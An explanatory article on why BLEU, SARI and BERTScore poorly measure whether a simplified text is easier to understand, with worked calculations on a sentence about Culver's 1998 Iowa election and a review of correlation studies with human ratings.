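# Why BLEU, BERTScore and similar metrics miss whether a rewritten text is easier to understand

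## What a rewrite is for and what can be measured

Text simplification means rewriting a text so that it is easier to read, while keeping its main idea and as much of the rest of its meaning as possible. Editors do this by hand, replacing rare words with common ones, splitting long sentences and cutting what readers don't need. Researchers in natural language processing have built systems that do the same automatically. The intended readers include children, language learners, people with reading or cognitive disabilities, and people reading medical papers outside their own field.

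Asking readers whether a rewritten text is good takes time and money, so developers rely on automatic metrics. These programs take the text, usually along with a human editor's version, and return a number. Two of the most common are BLEU, which counts the word sequences the two versions share, and BERTScore, which compares the versions using a language model's numerical representations of their words. Both measure similarity, but a text can closely resemble a good rewrite and still leave its reader worse informed.

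### Three kinds of rewrite

Simplification in the strict sense restates the original's content in easier language. Most automatic systems have simplified one sentence at a time, as Alva-Manchego, Scarton and Specia noted in *The (Un)Suitability of Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Text Simplification* (2021), but human editors tend to rework whole passages.

Stoll, Kerwer and colleagues (2022), in *Plain language summaries*, define a plain language summary as a fairly short text for laypeople that accompanies the abstract of a scientific publication and gives a balanced account of the whole article. One sport psychology journal allows 50 words, while Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, allows up to 700. These summaries are often compulsory. According to *Jargon and Readability in Plain Language Summaries of Health Research*, the European Union requires one for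 every clinical trial, and the two main state-backed funders of health research in the United Kingdom require one with every proposal. Any summary of a long trial report has to leave out most of the report, so an omission is a fault only if the reader needed the missing information.

Other rewrites add material to explain the original. Srikanth and Li (2020), in *Elaborative Simplification*, studied news articles that professional editors had rewritten for schoolchildren. One original mentioned that some mummies still have arteries, and that scientists can sometimes tell whether the arteries had hardened. The children's version added a sentence defining an artery as a tube that moves blood through the body. Srikanth and Li count a sentence as an elaboration if its content appears in the rewrite but not in the original.

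In practice the three overlap, since plain language summaries often define terms. They also share a purpose. The International Plain Language Federation's *What is plain language?* calls a communication plain if its intended readers can easily find what they need, understand it and use it. That definition underlies the International Organization for Standardization's plain language standard. Only 7% of the standard's roughly 485 ideas are about word choice. By this definition, judging whether a text is plain requires knowing who will read it and what for.

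### Source, candidate and reference

In evaluation, the original text is called the source and the rewrite being judged is called the candidate. A reference is a rewrite by a person that the candidate is compared with, and one source may have several references.

| Role | Text |
|---|---|
| Source | In 1998, Culver ran for Iowa Secretary of State and was victorious. |
| Candidate: Rewrite A | In 1998, Culver ran for Iowa Secretary of State. |
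| Candidate: Rewrite B | Culver won the 1998 election for Iowa Secretary of State. |
| Reference 1 | Culver ran and won Iowa's secretary of State in 1998. |
| Reference 2 | In 1998, Culver successfully ran for Iowa Secretary of State. |
| Reference 3 | In 1998, Culver ran for Iowa Secretary of State. He won the election. |

Rewrite A is the real output of a simplification system, published by Alva-Manchego and colleagues with the source and the three references. Rewrite B is a made-up example, added for contrast. The references differ considerably. One is clumsy, another reduces the victory to the adverb "successfully", and Reference 3 uses two sentences. Rewrite B is a good simplification, although its wording doesn't quite match any of the references. Rewrite A matches the first sentence of Reference 3 word for word but omits the second, which contains the main news.

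### Five questions about a rewrite

Asking whether Rewrite A is better than Rewrite B combines at least five questions, which need different evidence.

Raters can judge fluency from the candidate alone. *DETECT* (2025), a study of metrics for simplified German, has them score grammar and natural flow from 0 to 100. Another system output in the data of Alva-Manchego and colleagues begins "Below is some useful links", which is ungrammatical but not misleading. Rewrites A and B are both fluent, so fluency does not distinguish them.

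To judge whether a rewrite keeps the meaning, the rater also needs the source. On the *DETECT* scale for meaning, 100 stands for a rewrite that keeps the full meaning, 50 for one with notable omissions, and 25 for one that has lost the basic meaning. Rewrite B should score at or near 100. Rewrite A belongs in the lower half, and its exact score depends on whether the rater takes the sentence to be about a candidacy or a win.

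One way to measure a rewrite is to ask people whether it is simpler. Alva-Manchego and colleagues showed raters the source and the rewrite together and asked how far they agreed, from 0 to 100, that the rewrite was easier to understand. Fifteen people rated each rewrite, and the researchers rescaled each rater's scores by that rater's own average and spread. Rewrite A scored 0.551, about half a standard deviation above what the raters usually gave. This is a reasonable judgment, since a sentence with less in it is often easier to understand.

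One reason to measure simplicity and meaning preservation separately is that they often move in opposite directions, as Cripwell, Legrand and Gardent (2024) point out in *Evaluating Document Simplification*. A rewrite that hardly changes the source keeps its meaning but is no easier to read, while drastic cutting can make the text simpler at the expense of its meaning. A developer cannot tell from a single combined score which of the two went wrong.

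Researchers can measure whether readers understand more by testing them on the text. A reader of Rewrite A cannot tell whether Culver won, and Agrawal and Carpuat (2024), in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, allowed for such cases by letting readers mark a question as unanswerable. Readers' ratings of how simple a text is do not reliably predict their test results. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, compared summaries by GPT-4, a language model from 2023, with summaries by people. Lay readers rated the two about equally simple but answered more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human-written ones. However, in a larger experiment with 4,563 participants, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, found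 that simplified texts improved both test scores and perceived ease.

A rewrite may need to add background that the reader lacks. Neither rewrite explains what Iowa's Secretary of State does, so a reader who knows only the federal office of that name might take Culver for a diplomat. A few added words, such as "the official who oversees the state's elections", would prevent the mistake. But those words are not in the source, and the *DETECT* scale lowers the score for added information as well as for omissions, so a strict rater of meaning preservation could mark the more helpful text down.

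Whether a rewrite is easier to understand also depends on who is reading. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) asked laypeople in the United States which health topics they recognised. About 83% recognised depression and about 6% recognised nephritis, an inflammation of the kidneys. Nearly all of these readers would need a summary to define nephritis, but most would not need a definition of depression.

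The last two questions rest on the idea of a comprehension-relevant difference, which is a change in the text that alters what a reader can correctly answer or do. Dropping "and was victorious" is such a difference, but moving "1998" from the front of the sentence to the middle is not. The number of words that change is a poor guide. Rewrite A loses the result of the election by deleting three words, while Rewrite B rebuilds the whole sentence and loses nothing. In a drug leaflet, deleting the word "not" could change what a patient does.

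The idea is relative to both the reader and the test. An explanation of Iowa's offices makes no difference to someone who votes there, and whether a difference shows up in a test depends on what the test covers. Rewrite A would pass if a quiz asked only for the year and the office. Agrawal and Carpuat acknowledge this limit in their own work, where the questions cover only part of what each passage conveys.

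### Correlation at the level of systems and of single texts

To check a metric, researchers collect scores from people for a set of candidates, compute the metric for the same candidates, and see whether the two sets of numbers rise and fall together. The usual summary is a correlation coefficient. If text i has the metric score xᵢ and the human score yᵢ, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, Pearson's coefficient is

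r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

A text adds to the numerator when its two scores are both above average or both below, and subtracts from it when one is above and the other below. The result lies between −1 and 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks instead of raw scores. Kendall's τ, in its basic form, is the share of pairs of texts that the metric and people put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

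The formula does not specify what counts as one data point, and the result depends heavily on that choice. In the invented example below, three systems each rewrote the same four texts. Each cell gives the average rating from people, out of 10, followed by the metric's score, out of 100.

| System | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 / 49 | 9 / 31 | 2 / 28 | 8 / 52 | 5 / 40 |
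| L | 9 / 42 | 3 / 58 | 8 / 62 | 4 / 38 | 6 / 50 |
| M | 10 / 70 | 4 / 50 | 5 / 75 | 9 / 45 | 7 / 60 |

In the last column, people prefer M to L and L to K, the metric's averages follow the same order in even steps, and the system-level correlation r is exactly 1. Across the twelve individual rewrites, the item-level correlation is only 0.16, which is close to useless. For Text 2, the metric exactly reverses people's order and gives its lowest score to the version they liked best by a wide margin. The metric scores some texts too high and others too low, and these errors cancel when averaged over a system's output.

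The item level is also called the segment, sentence or summary level, and there is more than one way to calculate it. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) distinguish three methods: pooling all the texts, correlating the systems' scores on each input and averaging the results, and correlating the texts within each system and averaging the results. For the table above, these give 0.16, 0.21 and 0.00. On real data, Gao, Hu and colleagues found that the choice of method changes which metrics rank highest, and that some studies do not clearly report which method they used. A statement that a metric "correlates with human judgement" is therefore hard to interpret if it doesn't specify the method.

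Which level matters depends on the decision. According to *CHI* (2026), a proposal for a metric of factual errors in summaries, choosing between models requires system-level agreement, while flagging a bad summary requires agreement on individual summaries. A hospital could therefore use a metric like the invented one to pick a summariser, but not to stop a misleading summary before it reaches a patient.

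Real metrics show the same gap. In machine translation, where BLEU originated, *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that BLEU's correlation with human ratings is above 0.9 at the system level but below 0.5 for single segments, on translations into English. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues, 2025) tested metrics on six Indian languages and found that the correlation on single texts was only about 0.23 for BERTScore and 0.17 for BLEU.

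A high system-level correlation can also rest on very few data points. Three systems have only six possible orders, so a metric that ranked them at random would be right one time in six. Even with nine systems, one can change the correlation a lot. Agrawal and Carpuat ranked nine systems by how many questions people could answer after reading their output, and compared that ranking with the metrics' rankings. One form of BERTScore had a correlation of 0.42 with the readers' results, but this fell to 0.17 when they left out a single system, whose texts had lost most of the information needed to answer the questions.

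## Counting shared words: BLEU and SARI

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced BLEU in *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2002) so that developers of translation systems would not have to consult human judges after every change. BLEU compares a system's output with several human translations. It ranked five sets of translations between Chinese and English in the same order as the judges did, and it became the standard score in machine translation.

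Simplification researchers adopted BLEU from machine translation. Matching sentences from English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia resemble the bilingual sentence pairs used to train translation systems, so researchers trained translation software to turn ordinary English into simple English and scored the results with BLEU. Few of them checked whether BLEU was suitable for simplification, as Sulem, Abend and Rappoport point out in *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification* (2018). One early check, from 2012, used 20 source sentences with five simplifications each. It found that BLEU rose with rated simplicity and had no relation to meaning preservation, but larger studies later found the reverse.

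### How BLEU works

BLEU breaks the candidate into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, for n from 1 to 4. Punctuation marks count as words. For each n, the program computes a precision pₙ, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference:

pₙ = Σ min(count of g in the candidate, highest count of g in any one reference) / (number of n-grams in the candidate)

The sum runs over the distinct n-grams g in the candidate. Taking the minimum is called clipping. Without it, the candidate "Culver Culver Culver" would have a perfect single-word precision, because each of its words occurs in a reference. No reference contains the name more than once, so clipping allows only one match and p₁ is 1/3.

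Precision takes no account of what the candidate leaves out. The fragment "Iowa Secretary of State" has four perfect precisions, since Reference 2 contains all of it. BLEU therefore multiplies the geometric mean of the precisions by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

c is the candidate's length and r is the length of the reference closest in length. The fragment has 4 words and the reference has 12, so the penalty is e^(−2) and the fragment's score falls to about 0.14. Papers usually multiply scores by 100 and would report 14.

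Because BLEU uses a geometric mean, a single precision of zero makes the whole score zero. This rarely matters for a test set, because the program adds up the matches over all sentences before dividing. But a sentence scored on its own gets zero if it has no matching run of four words, unless the software applies smoothing.

### BLEU on the Culver sentence

The table shows the calculation for the running example. The calculation uses all three references, is case-sensitive and counts punctuation. The last row is a new text that changes one word of Reference 3, so that it ends "He lost the election."

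| Candidate | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite A (omits the victory) | 11/11 | 10/10 | 9/9 | 8/8 | 0.91 | 91 |
| Source, unchanged | 12/14 | 9/13 | 8/12 | 7/11 | 1 | 71 |
| Rewrite B (keeps the victory) | 11/11 | 6/10 | 4/9 | 3/8 | 0.91 | 51 |
| False version ("He lost the election") | 15/16 | 13/15 | 11/14 | 9/13 | 1 | 82 |

Rewrite A has the highest score because every run of words in it occurs in Reference 3. It is one word shorter than the nearest references, so the brevity penalty lowers its score by 9%. The penalty depends on how many words are missing, not which ones, so leaving out the election result lowers the score no more than leaving out an adverb.

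Every word in Rewrite B occurs somewhere in the references. Rewrite B loses points only on longer sequences of words, because no reference contains "the 1998 election for". A reader would hardly notice the difference in word order, but it lowers Rewrite B's score to half of what was possible.

The false version scores 30 points higher than Rewrite B. Its one wrong word breaks one single-word match, two matches of two words, three of three words and four of four words, but the other fifteen words and punctuation marks all match. BLEU gives every word equal weight, which Sulem and colleagues list among the defects that translation researchers had already reported. Another is that a huge number of different sentences can receive the same score.

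(The source's 14 words are equally far from references of 12 and 16. The usual convention picks the shorter, which means no penalty. With the longer one, the source would score 61.)

### Dependence on the references

These scores depend on which references the evaluator has. Removing Reference 3 lowers Rewrite A's score from 91 to 76. With Reference 1 alone, both rewrites score zero because neither shares a three-word sequence with it. *Rethinking Automatic Evaluation in Sentence Simplification* (2021) describes this as a limitation of both BLEU and SARI, which agree less with human judgement when there are few references.

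More references help, but the instructions given to their writers also matter. *ASSET* (Alva-Manchego, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compares several kinds of references for the standard English test sentences. TurkCorpus has eight references per sentence, written by online workers who replaced difficult words and idioms but were told not to delete content or split sentences. In HSplit, editors only split sentences. The ASSET collection has ten references per sentence, written by workers who were free to paraphrase, split and delete. About 20% of its references split the sentence, compared with under 5% of TurkCorpus's.

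One published example begins with a sentence about a man who settled in London. The TurkCorpus reference reads "He rooted in London, devoting himself mainly to practical teaching." The other versions have the following scores against that reference alone.

| Candidate | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Source: He settled in London, devoting himself chiefly to practical teaching. | 55 |
| HSplit: He settled in London. He devoted himself chiefly to practical teaching. | 25 |
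| ASSET: He lived in London. He was a teacher. | 0 |

The score falls as the text gets easier. The ASSET version loses some detail, but the HSplit version loses none and still scores less than half as much as the untouched original. The reference is also worse than the source in one respect, because it replaces "settled" with "rooted".

### The reward for copying

In both examples, the source sentence scored well without any simplification. The source and the reference are in the same language, and editors leave most words unchanged, so a system can get a high BLEU score by copying the source. This cannot happen when translating Chinese into English, because the source shares almost nothing with the reference.

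In *Optimizing Statistical Machine Translation for Text Simplification* (2016), the paper that introduced TurkCorpus, Xu, Napoles and colleagues observed that BLEU gives high scores to outputs close or identical to the input, especially when there are several references. Sulem and colleagues reported that unchanged sentences scored 59.9 against a single reference from Simple English Wikipedia and 94.6 against TurkCorpus's eight. The ASSET comparison found that about 16% of TurkCorpus's references are exact copies of the source, compared with 0.4% of ASSET's, which partly explains the higher score.

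### SARI's three parts

Xu and colleagues proposed a different score, SARI, short for "system output against references and against the input". It compares the candidate with the source as well as the references, to measure how far the words the system added, kept and deleted match the editors' choices.

The add part scores new words, meaning words that are not in the source. Precision is the share of the candidate's new words that occur in at least one reference. Recall is the share of all the new words in the references that the candidate uses. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, which equals 2PR/(P + R).

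For the keep part, each source word's weight is the fraction of references that keep it. Precision is the average weight of the words the candidate kept. Recall is the total weight of those words divided by the total weight of all the source's words. The score is again F1.

The delete part is the average of 1 − w over the words the candidate removed. Removing a word that no reference keeps scores 1, and removing one that every reference keeps scores 0. Xu and colleagues left recall out of this part because they thought deleting too many words did more harm than deleting too few.

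SARI is the plain average of the three scores. The full version does this calculation for runs of one, two, three and four words and averages the results.

Rewrite A adds no words, so its add score is 0. It keeps 11 of the source's 14 words. The weights of those 11 add up to 9⅔, and the weights of all 14 add up to 10, so precision is 9⅔ ÷ 11 = 0.88, recall is 9⅔ ÷ 10 = 0.97 and F1 is 0.92. It deletes "and", "was" and "victorious". Reference 1 contains "and", so deleting it earns two thirds of a point. The other two deletions earn a full point each, so the average is 0.89.

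Rewrite B adds "won", "the" and "election". All three occur in the references, so precision is 1. The references contain eight words that the source lacks, so recall is 3/8 and F1 is 0.55. Rewrite B keeps eight words from the source, for a keep score of 0.81. Its deletion score is only 0.56, mostly because it drops "ran", which all three references keep, and the opening "In" and its comma, which two of them keep.

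| Candidate | Add | Keep | Delete | SARI, single words | SARI, runs of 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, unchanged | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Rewrite A | 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Rewrite B | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| False version | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

SARI does solve the problem of copying. The unchanged source falls to the bottom of the table because it adds and deletes nothing, so it can earn points only for what it keeps. On single words, Rewrite B also moves slightly ahead of Rewrite A, but only because of the add part. Rewrite A, which omits the victory, scores higher on both keep and delete. SARI counts dropping "was victorious" as a correct deletion because none of the references uses those words. The references express the victory in other words, but Rewrite A gets credit for the deletion without supplying a replacement.

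The full version of SARI again scores Rewrite A above Rewrite B, 0.61 to 0.49. As with BLEU, this is because Rewrite B reorders the sentence, so few of its longer runs of words match anything. The false version scores higher than both rewrites on either calculation because it keeps and deletes the same words as Rewrite A, and most of the words it adds are in Reference 3.

SARI scores can depend as much on details of the calculation as on the quality of the text. When Rewrite A drops the source's last three words, "State" ends up next to the full stop, and the original software counts this pair as a new phrase that the system added. *Controllable Text Simplification with Explicit Paraphrasing* (2020) reports the same flaw when "is very beautiful" becomes "is beautiful", and corrects for it. Papers also differ in how they score deletions. The paraphrasing paper uses precision, as Xu and colleagues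 did, while *Semi-Supervised Text Simplification with Back-Translation and Asymmetric Denoising Autoencoders* (2020) describes SARI as an average of three F1 scores. Using F1 for all three parts increases Rewrite B's single-word lead from 0.04 to 0.11. SARI scores from different papers may not be comparable unless the papers used the same software.

### The reward for deleting

Deleting text is the easiest way for a system to get a higher SARI score than the unchanged source. *GRS* (2022), which describes a simplification system, breaks down the SARI scores on Newsela, a collection of news articles that professional editors rewrote for several reading levels. Scores here range from 0 to 100.

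| Output | Add | Keep | Delete | SARI | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, unchanged | 0.00 | 36.72 | 0.00 | 12.24 | 23.0 |
| A 2020 system by Kumar and colleagues | 1.01 | 36.51 | 77.58 | 38.36 | 9.6 |

The 2020 system gained about 26 points over the unchanged text, nearly all of them from the delete part. Its add score was close to zero, and its keep score was slightly lower than the source's. Most of the other systems showed a similar pattern. Newsela's editors also cut heavily, so these systems are imitating them to some extent. But the score gives little indication of whether a system cut the same things for the same reasons.

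*Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* (2023), a benchmark covering many languages, includes two simple baselines. One copies the source and gets a high BLEU score. The other cuts the last 20% of the words and gets a high SARI score because it balances keeping and deleting words. Rewrite A is essentially the second baseline, since it only drops the source's last three words. English sentences often put new information at the end, where these cuts are made.

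Some developers have used BLEU as a check on SARI. *Semi-Supervised Text Simplification* warns that SARI can be high even when the output is ungrammatical or irrelevant. The system's developers chose the version with the highest SARI score, but discarded any version with a BLEU score below a minimum of 20 for Newsela and 70 for a Wikipedia test set. The gap between the two minimums shows how much BLEU depends on the references. This check assumes that a low BLEU score indicates damage. In the Culver example, a minimum of 70 would accept the unchanged source, the rewrite that omits the victory and the false version, but reject Rewrite B.

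### BLEU against human ratings

Sulem and colleagues tested BLEU on sentence splitting. Four annotators worked on the 359 sentences of the TurkCorpus test set. Two split each sentence as much as they could without harming its grammar or meaning, and the other two split only where it made the sentence simpler. On average they split 72% of the sentences. For this experiment, Sulem and colleagues treated the resulting rewrites, called HSplit, as the output of a very good system.

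Three native English speakers then rated 70 of the sentences in each version, alongside the unchanged sources and the output of six automatic systems. They scored grammar and meaning preservation from 1 to 5, and simplicity from −2 to +2. The unchanged text scored 94.6 on BLEU, and the human splits averaged 73.0. The raters saw a much smaller difference. For meaning, they gave the unchanged text 5.00, since it was identical to the source, and the splits 4.70. For grammar, they gave 4.80 and 4.43.

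Sulem and colleagues then computed Spearman's ρ between each metric and each human rating, first for the seven versions that contain no splits and then with the human splits included. For comparison, they added a very crude measure that uses no references, closeness to the source, which is the negative of the number of edits needed to turn the source into the output.

| Metric | Meaning, no splits | Meaning, with splits | Simplicity, no splits | Simplicity, with splits |
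|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (8 references) | 0.89 | 0.13 | −0.59 | −0.42 |
| SARI (8 references) | −0.86 | −0.72 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Closeness to the source | 0.86 | 0.51 | −0.88 | −0.68 |

BLEU correlated negatively with simplicity both with and without sentence splits, so the versions people found simpler tended to score lower. Its correlation with meaning was high without splits but nearly disappeared when human splits were included. The measure of closeness to the original did about as well as BLEU without splits and better with them. Without splits, BLEU also correlated at 0.82 with closeness itself. In this experiment, BLEU seems to have largely measured how little a system had changed the text.

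These numbers are uncertain. Seven versions is a small sample, and the figure of −0.59 for simplicity has a p-value of 0.08. The set with splits has twelve entries, but four are the annotators' versions and a fifth is their average, so the human splits count more than once. The versions also differed by only about half a point in average simplicity, on a scale that spans four. However, there is a simple explanation for the drop from 0.89 to 0.13, which is that the raters approved of the splits and the references didn't contain any. The London example reproduces this effect on one sentence.

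Sulem and colleagues also tested BLEU against references that do split sentences, using HSplit to score six systems that specialise in splitting. Across the systems, BLEU's correlation was 0.11 with meaning and −0.70 with simplicity. But six systems is again a very small sample, and their meaning ratings lay within 0.37 of a point of each other. The 420 individual outputs give a firmer basis. On these, BLEU's correlation was 0.43 with meaning and 0.17 with simplicity, while closeness to the source correlated more strongly with both, at 0.66 and 0.21.

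### The case for keeping BLEU

The best argument for BLEU comes from Sulem and colleagues' own table. When no one splits sentences, BLEU's ranking of the versions matched people's ranking for meaning almost perfectly, and its correlation with grammar was 0.61. In 2016, Xu and colleagues had also found that BLEU predicted grammar and meaning better than SARI did, but it failed to predict simplicity, and they recommended SARI for that. In Sulem and colleagues' data, SARI's ranking is close to the reverse of people's ranking for meaning, so a developer who looks only at SARI will tend to choose the systems that lose the most meaning.

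Several later projects kept BLEU for these reasons. *Automatic Lexical Simplification for Turkish* (2022) describes a system that replaces difficult words one at a time. The paper reports BLEU for comparison with other work, and on the grounds that the main objections to the metric concern operations such as sentence splitting, which the system does not perform. *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* reports BLEU as a check on grammar and meaning.

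The defence holds for systems that make small, local changes, but even there it doesn't establish that BLEU is the right tool. *Reference-less Quality Estimation of Text Simplification Systems* (2019) compared many ways of predicting human ratings without references, using data from a 2016 competition. The best predictors of grammar and meaning were translation metrics computed between the output and the source. A developer can therefore measure how far a system's output has strayed from the source without collecting eight references per sentence. But any such measure, like BLEU, favours an unchanged sentence. In the study's data, sentence length was the best available proxy for simplicity.

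BLEU is also a poor guide for systems that rewrite freely, as current language models usually do. In *Translate or Simplify First*, Dahan, Toledano and colleagues (2026) studied models that had to both translate and simplify text between English and French. A direct prompt asked for both at once, and other prompts asked for a translation first and then a simplification. On the ASSET sentences, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 68 on BLEU and 39.7 on SARI with the direct prompt, and 47 and 41.5 with a single prompt to translate and then simplify. The two metrics therefore rank these prompts in opposite order.

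Sulem is one of the paper's authors, and the paper reads the higher BLEU scores as a sign of fidelity to the source's meaning, but its own example gives reason for some caution. The source is about animals that change colour. The direct version is one long sentence ending in a mention of cephalopods, while the translate-then-simplify version is two sentences and gives squid and octopuses as examples. Both changes lower the word overlap, and neither would mislead a reader. Dahan and colleagues also use 30-odd linguistic measures and have people rate both meaning preservation and simplicity.

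### Still in use in 2026

For a while, simplification researchers seemed to be abandoning BLEU. In *Investigating Text Simplification Evaluation*, Vásquez-Rodríguez, Shardlow and colleagues (2021) wrote that most recent research in the field no longer considered it reliable. They used SARI, reasoning that it was the standard and that there was no better automatic measure of simplicity, but warned that a higher SARI score might not benefit the reader. A year earlier, the ASSET study had found that neither metric correlated strongly with people's simplicity ratings.

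Both metrics are still widely used. *DETECT* (March 2026) says that current evaluation of German simplification relies on SARI, BLEU and BERTScore. *SimpCue* (August 2026), a study on simplifying text in several languages, uses SARI as its primary metric and also reports BLEU, but notes that a valid simplification may differ from its single reference. Researchers acknowledge the metrics' weaknesses but still report the scores, partly so they can compare their results with earlier papers.

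The choice of metric also influences what developers build. The 2026 SimpleText competition asked participants to simplify sentences from Cochrane's medical reviews and ranked them by SARI. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (Condrey, 2026) describes the entry that ranked first among sentence-by-sentence systems, with a SARI of 47.4. A language model wrote several versions of each sentence, and a formula modelled on SARI's keep and delete parts picked one. The formula gave the most weight, 40%, to the share of the source's words that a version kept. It also favoured versions between 55% and 85% of the original length and penalised exact copies. The prompt told the model to keep most of the same words and not to add explanations or new information.

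This approach makes sense in a competition decided by SARI. Replacing "mortality" with "death" and removing confidence intervals, as the prompt also requires, probably helps most readers. But the system wouldn't explain what a placebo is to a patient who doesn't know, and an explanation in words the reference writer hadn't used would have lowered its SARI score.

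## Comparing meaning with embeddings: BERTScore

BLEU and SARI give no credit for a good word that none of the reference writers chose. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, proposed a metric that does, by comparing the numbers a language model uses to represent words. For example, "imported" can count as a near match for "foreign". They tested it on translations and image captions, and other researchers soon applied it to summaries and simplifications. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the most widespread metric of its kind.

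### How BERTScore works

An embedding is a list of numbers, often about a thousand, that represents a word. Older embeddings gave each word one fixed list. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, produces contextual embeddings, which also depend on the rest of the sentence, so "state" gets different numbers in "Secretary of State" and "a state of shock". Its developers trained it to predict hidden words in ordinary text from the words around them, so words that appear in similar surroundings tend to get similar embeddings. BERT also splits rare words into pieces, and the whole words and pieces it works with are called tokens.

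The similarity of two embeddings x and y is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = Σ xₖyₖ / (√(Σ xₖ²) · √(Σ yₖ²))

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it can in principle fall as low as −1. If the reference has k tokens x₁ to xₖ and the candidate has m tokens y₁ to yₘ, BERTScore computes

P = (1/m) · Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

R = (1/k) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

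and combines the two into F1, in the same way as SARI.

For precision, the program finds the most similar reference token for each candidate token and averages the similarities. For recall, it finds the most similar candidate token for each reference token and averages those. This is called greedy matching because each token is matched to the most similar one even if that one already has a match, which BLEU's clipping would prevent. With several references, the program scores the candidate against each one and returns the highest score.

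Users have to choose a model and one of its layers, since each layer produces its own embeddings. For English, Zhang and colleagues recommend layer 17 of RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer variant of BERT. They picked the layer whose scores best matched people's ratings of translations, so how easy a text is to read played no part in the choice. Users can also give rare words more weight, which helped noticeably with image captions but made little difference for translation. Zhang and colleagues left this weighting out of most of their tests.

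Raw scores rarely come anywhere near 0. To make them easier to read, Zhang and colleagues paired up random sentences, a million pairs for each language and model, and took the average score b as a baseline. The rescaled score is

(score − b) / (1 − b)

BERTScore's developers list both raw and rescaled scores for some German-to-English translations. These imply a baseline of about 0.83, which is the average raw score for two unrelated English sentences. With that baseline, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.41 after rescaling. Rescaling spreads the scores out without changing the order of the candidates.

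### What BERTScore fixed

In Zhang and colleagues' first example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first shares two words with the reference and the second shares only "cars". BERTScore can match "consumers" with "people", "prefer" with "like" and "imported" with "foreign", so it can give the better paraphrase the higher score.

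The same thing happened with real translations. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 pairs of reference and translation by similarity, once by people's ratings and once by each metric. One reference was "Hewlett-Packard to cut up to 30,000 jobs", which a system translated as "Hewlett-Packard will reduce jobs up to 30.000". This pair came 119th by people's ratings, 39th by BERTScore and 441st by BLEU. Over thousands of translated sentences, BERTScore also matched people's judgements better than BLEU did for every language pair tested.

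BERTScore handles word order better than BLEU too. The PAWS dataset contains sentence pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which share every word but differ in meaning. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a metric scores a true paraphrase above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. On ordinary pairs of questions, BLEU scored 0.71 and BERTScore 0.76. On the PAWS pairs, BLEU fell to 0.53 and BERTScore to 0.69, so BERTScore still scored the false paraphrase higher in about three in ten comparisons.

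BERTScore can still underrate a free paraphrase. One reference read "Currently the majority of staff are men", and the translation read "At the moment the men predominate among the staff". People ranked the pair 77th of 560, but BERTScore ranked it 525th, close to BLEU's 553rd. A person simplifying a text often rewords it this thoroughly.

### BERTScore on the Culver sentence

Rewrite A is identical to the first sentence of Reference 3 but lacks the second, "He won the election." Every token in Rewrite A also appears in the reference, so precision is close to 1. It may be slightly lower than 1 because the second sentence changes the context of the reference's other tokens, and therefore their embeddings.

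Recall should expose the omission. Reference 3 has 16 tokens, counting punctuation, and 11 of them match. If the other five each find a partner with a similarity of 0.6, an invented value, then

R = (11 × 1 + 5 × 0.6) / 16 = 0.875

F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.875) / (1 + 0.875) = 0.93

So a rewrite that omits the main news still scores 0.93, and the real score would probably be higher. With a baseline of 0.83, a token's best match usually has a similarity above 0.6, even in an unrelated sentence. If each omitted token scored 0.83 instead, recall would be 0.95 and F1 would be 0.97.

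The other references make the problem worse. Reference 2 expresses the victory in one word, "successfully", so Rewrite A lacks only one of the reference's 12 tokens. The table shows simplified scores for the four candidates from the previous section. A token scores 1 if it also occurs in the other text and 0.6 otherwise, and each candidate gets its best F1 over the three references.

| Candidate | Closest reference | Precision | Recall | F1 | BLEU |
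|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite A (omits the victory) | 2 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.983 | 91 |
| False version ("He lost the election") | 3 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 82 |
| Rewrite B (keeps the victory) | 3 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 51 |
| Source, unchanged | 2 | 0.914 | 0.967 | 0.940 | 71 |

Rewrite B scores higher than the unchanged source here, unlike on BLEU, because this rule doesn't penalize moving words around. But it still scores below the rewrite that leaves out the result and the one that gets it wrong. The order stays the same if 0.6 is replaced with any value from 0 up to 1. Real embeddings would give somewhat different scores. For example, the similarity between "victorious" and "successfully" would probably be above 0.6, which would raise the source's score.

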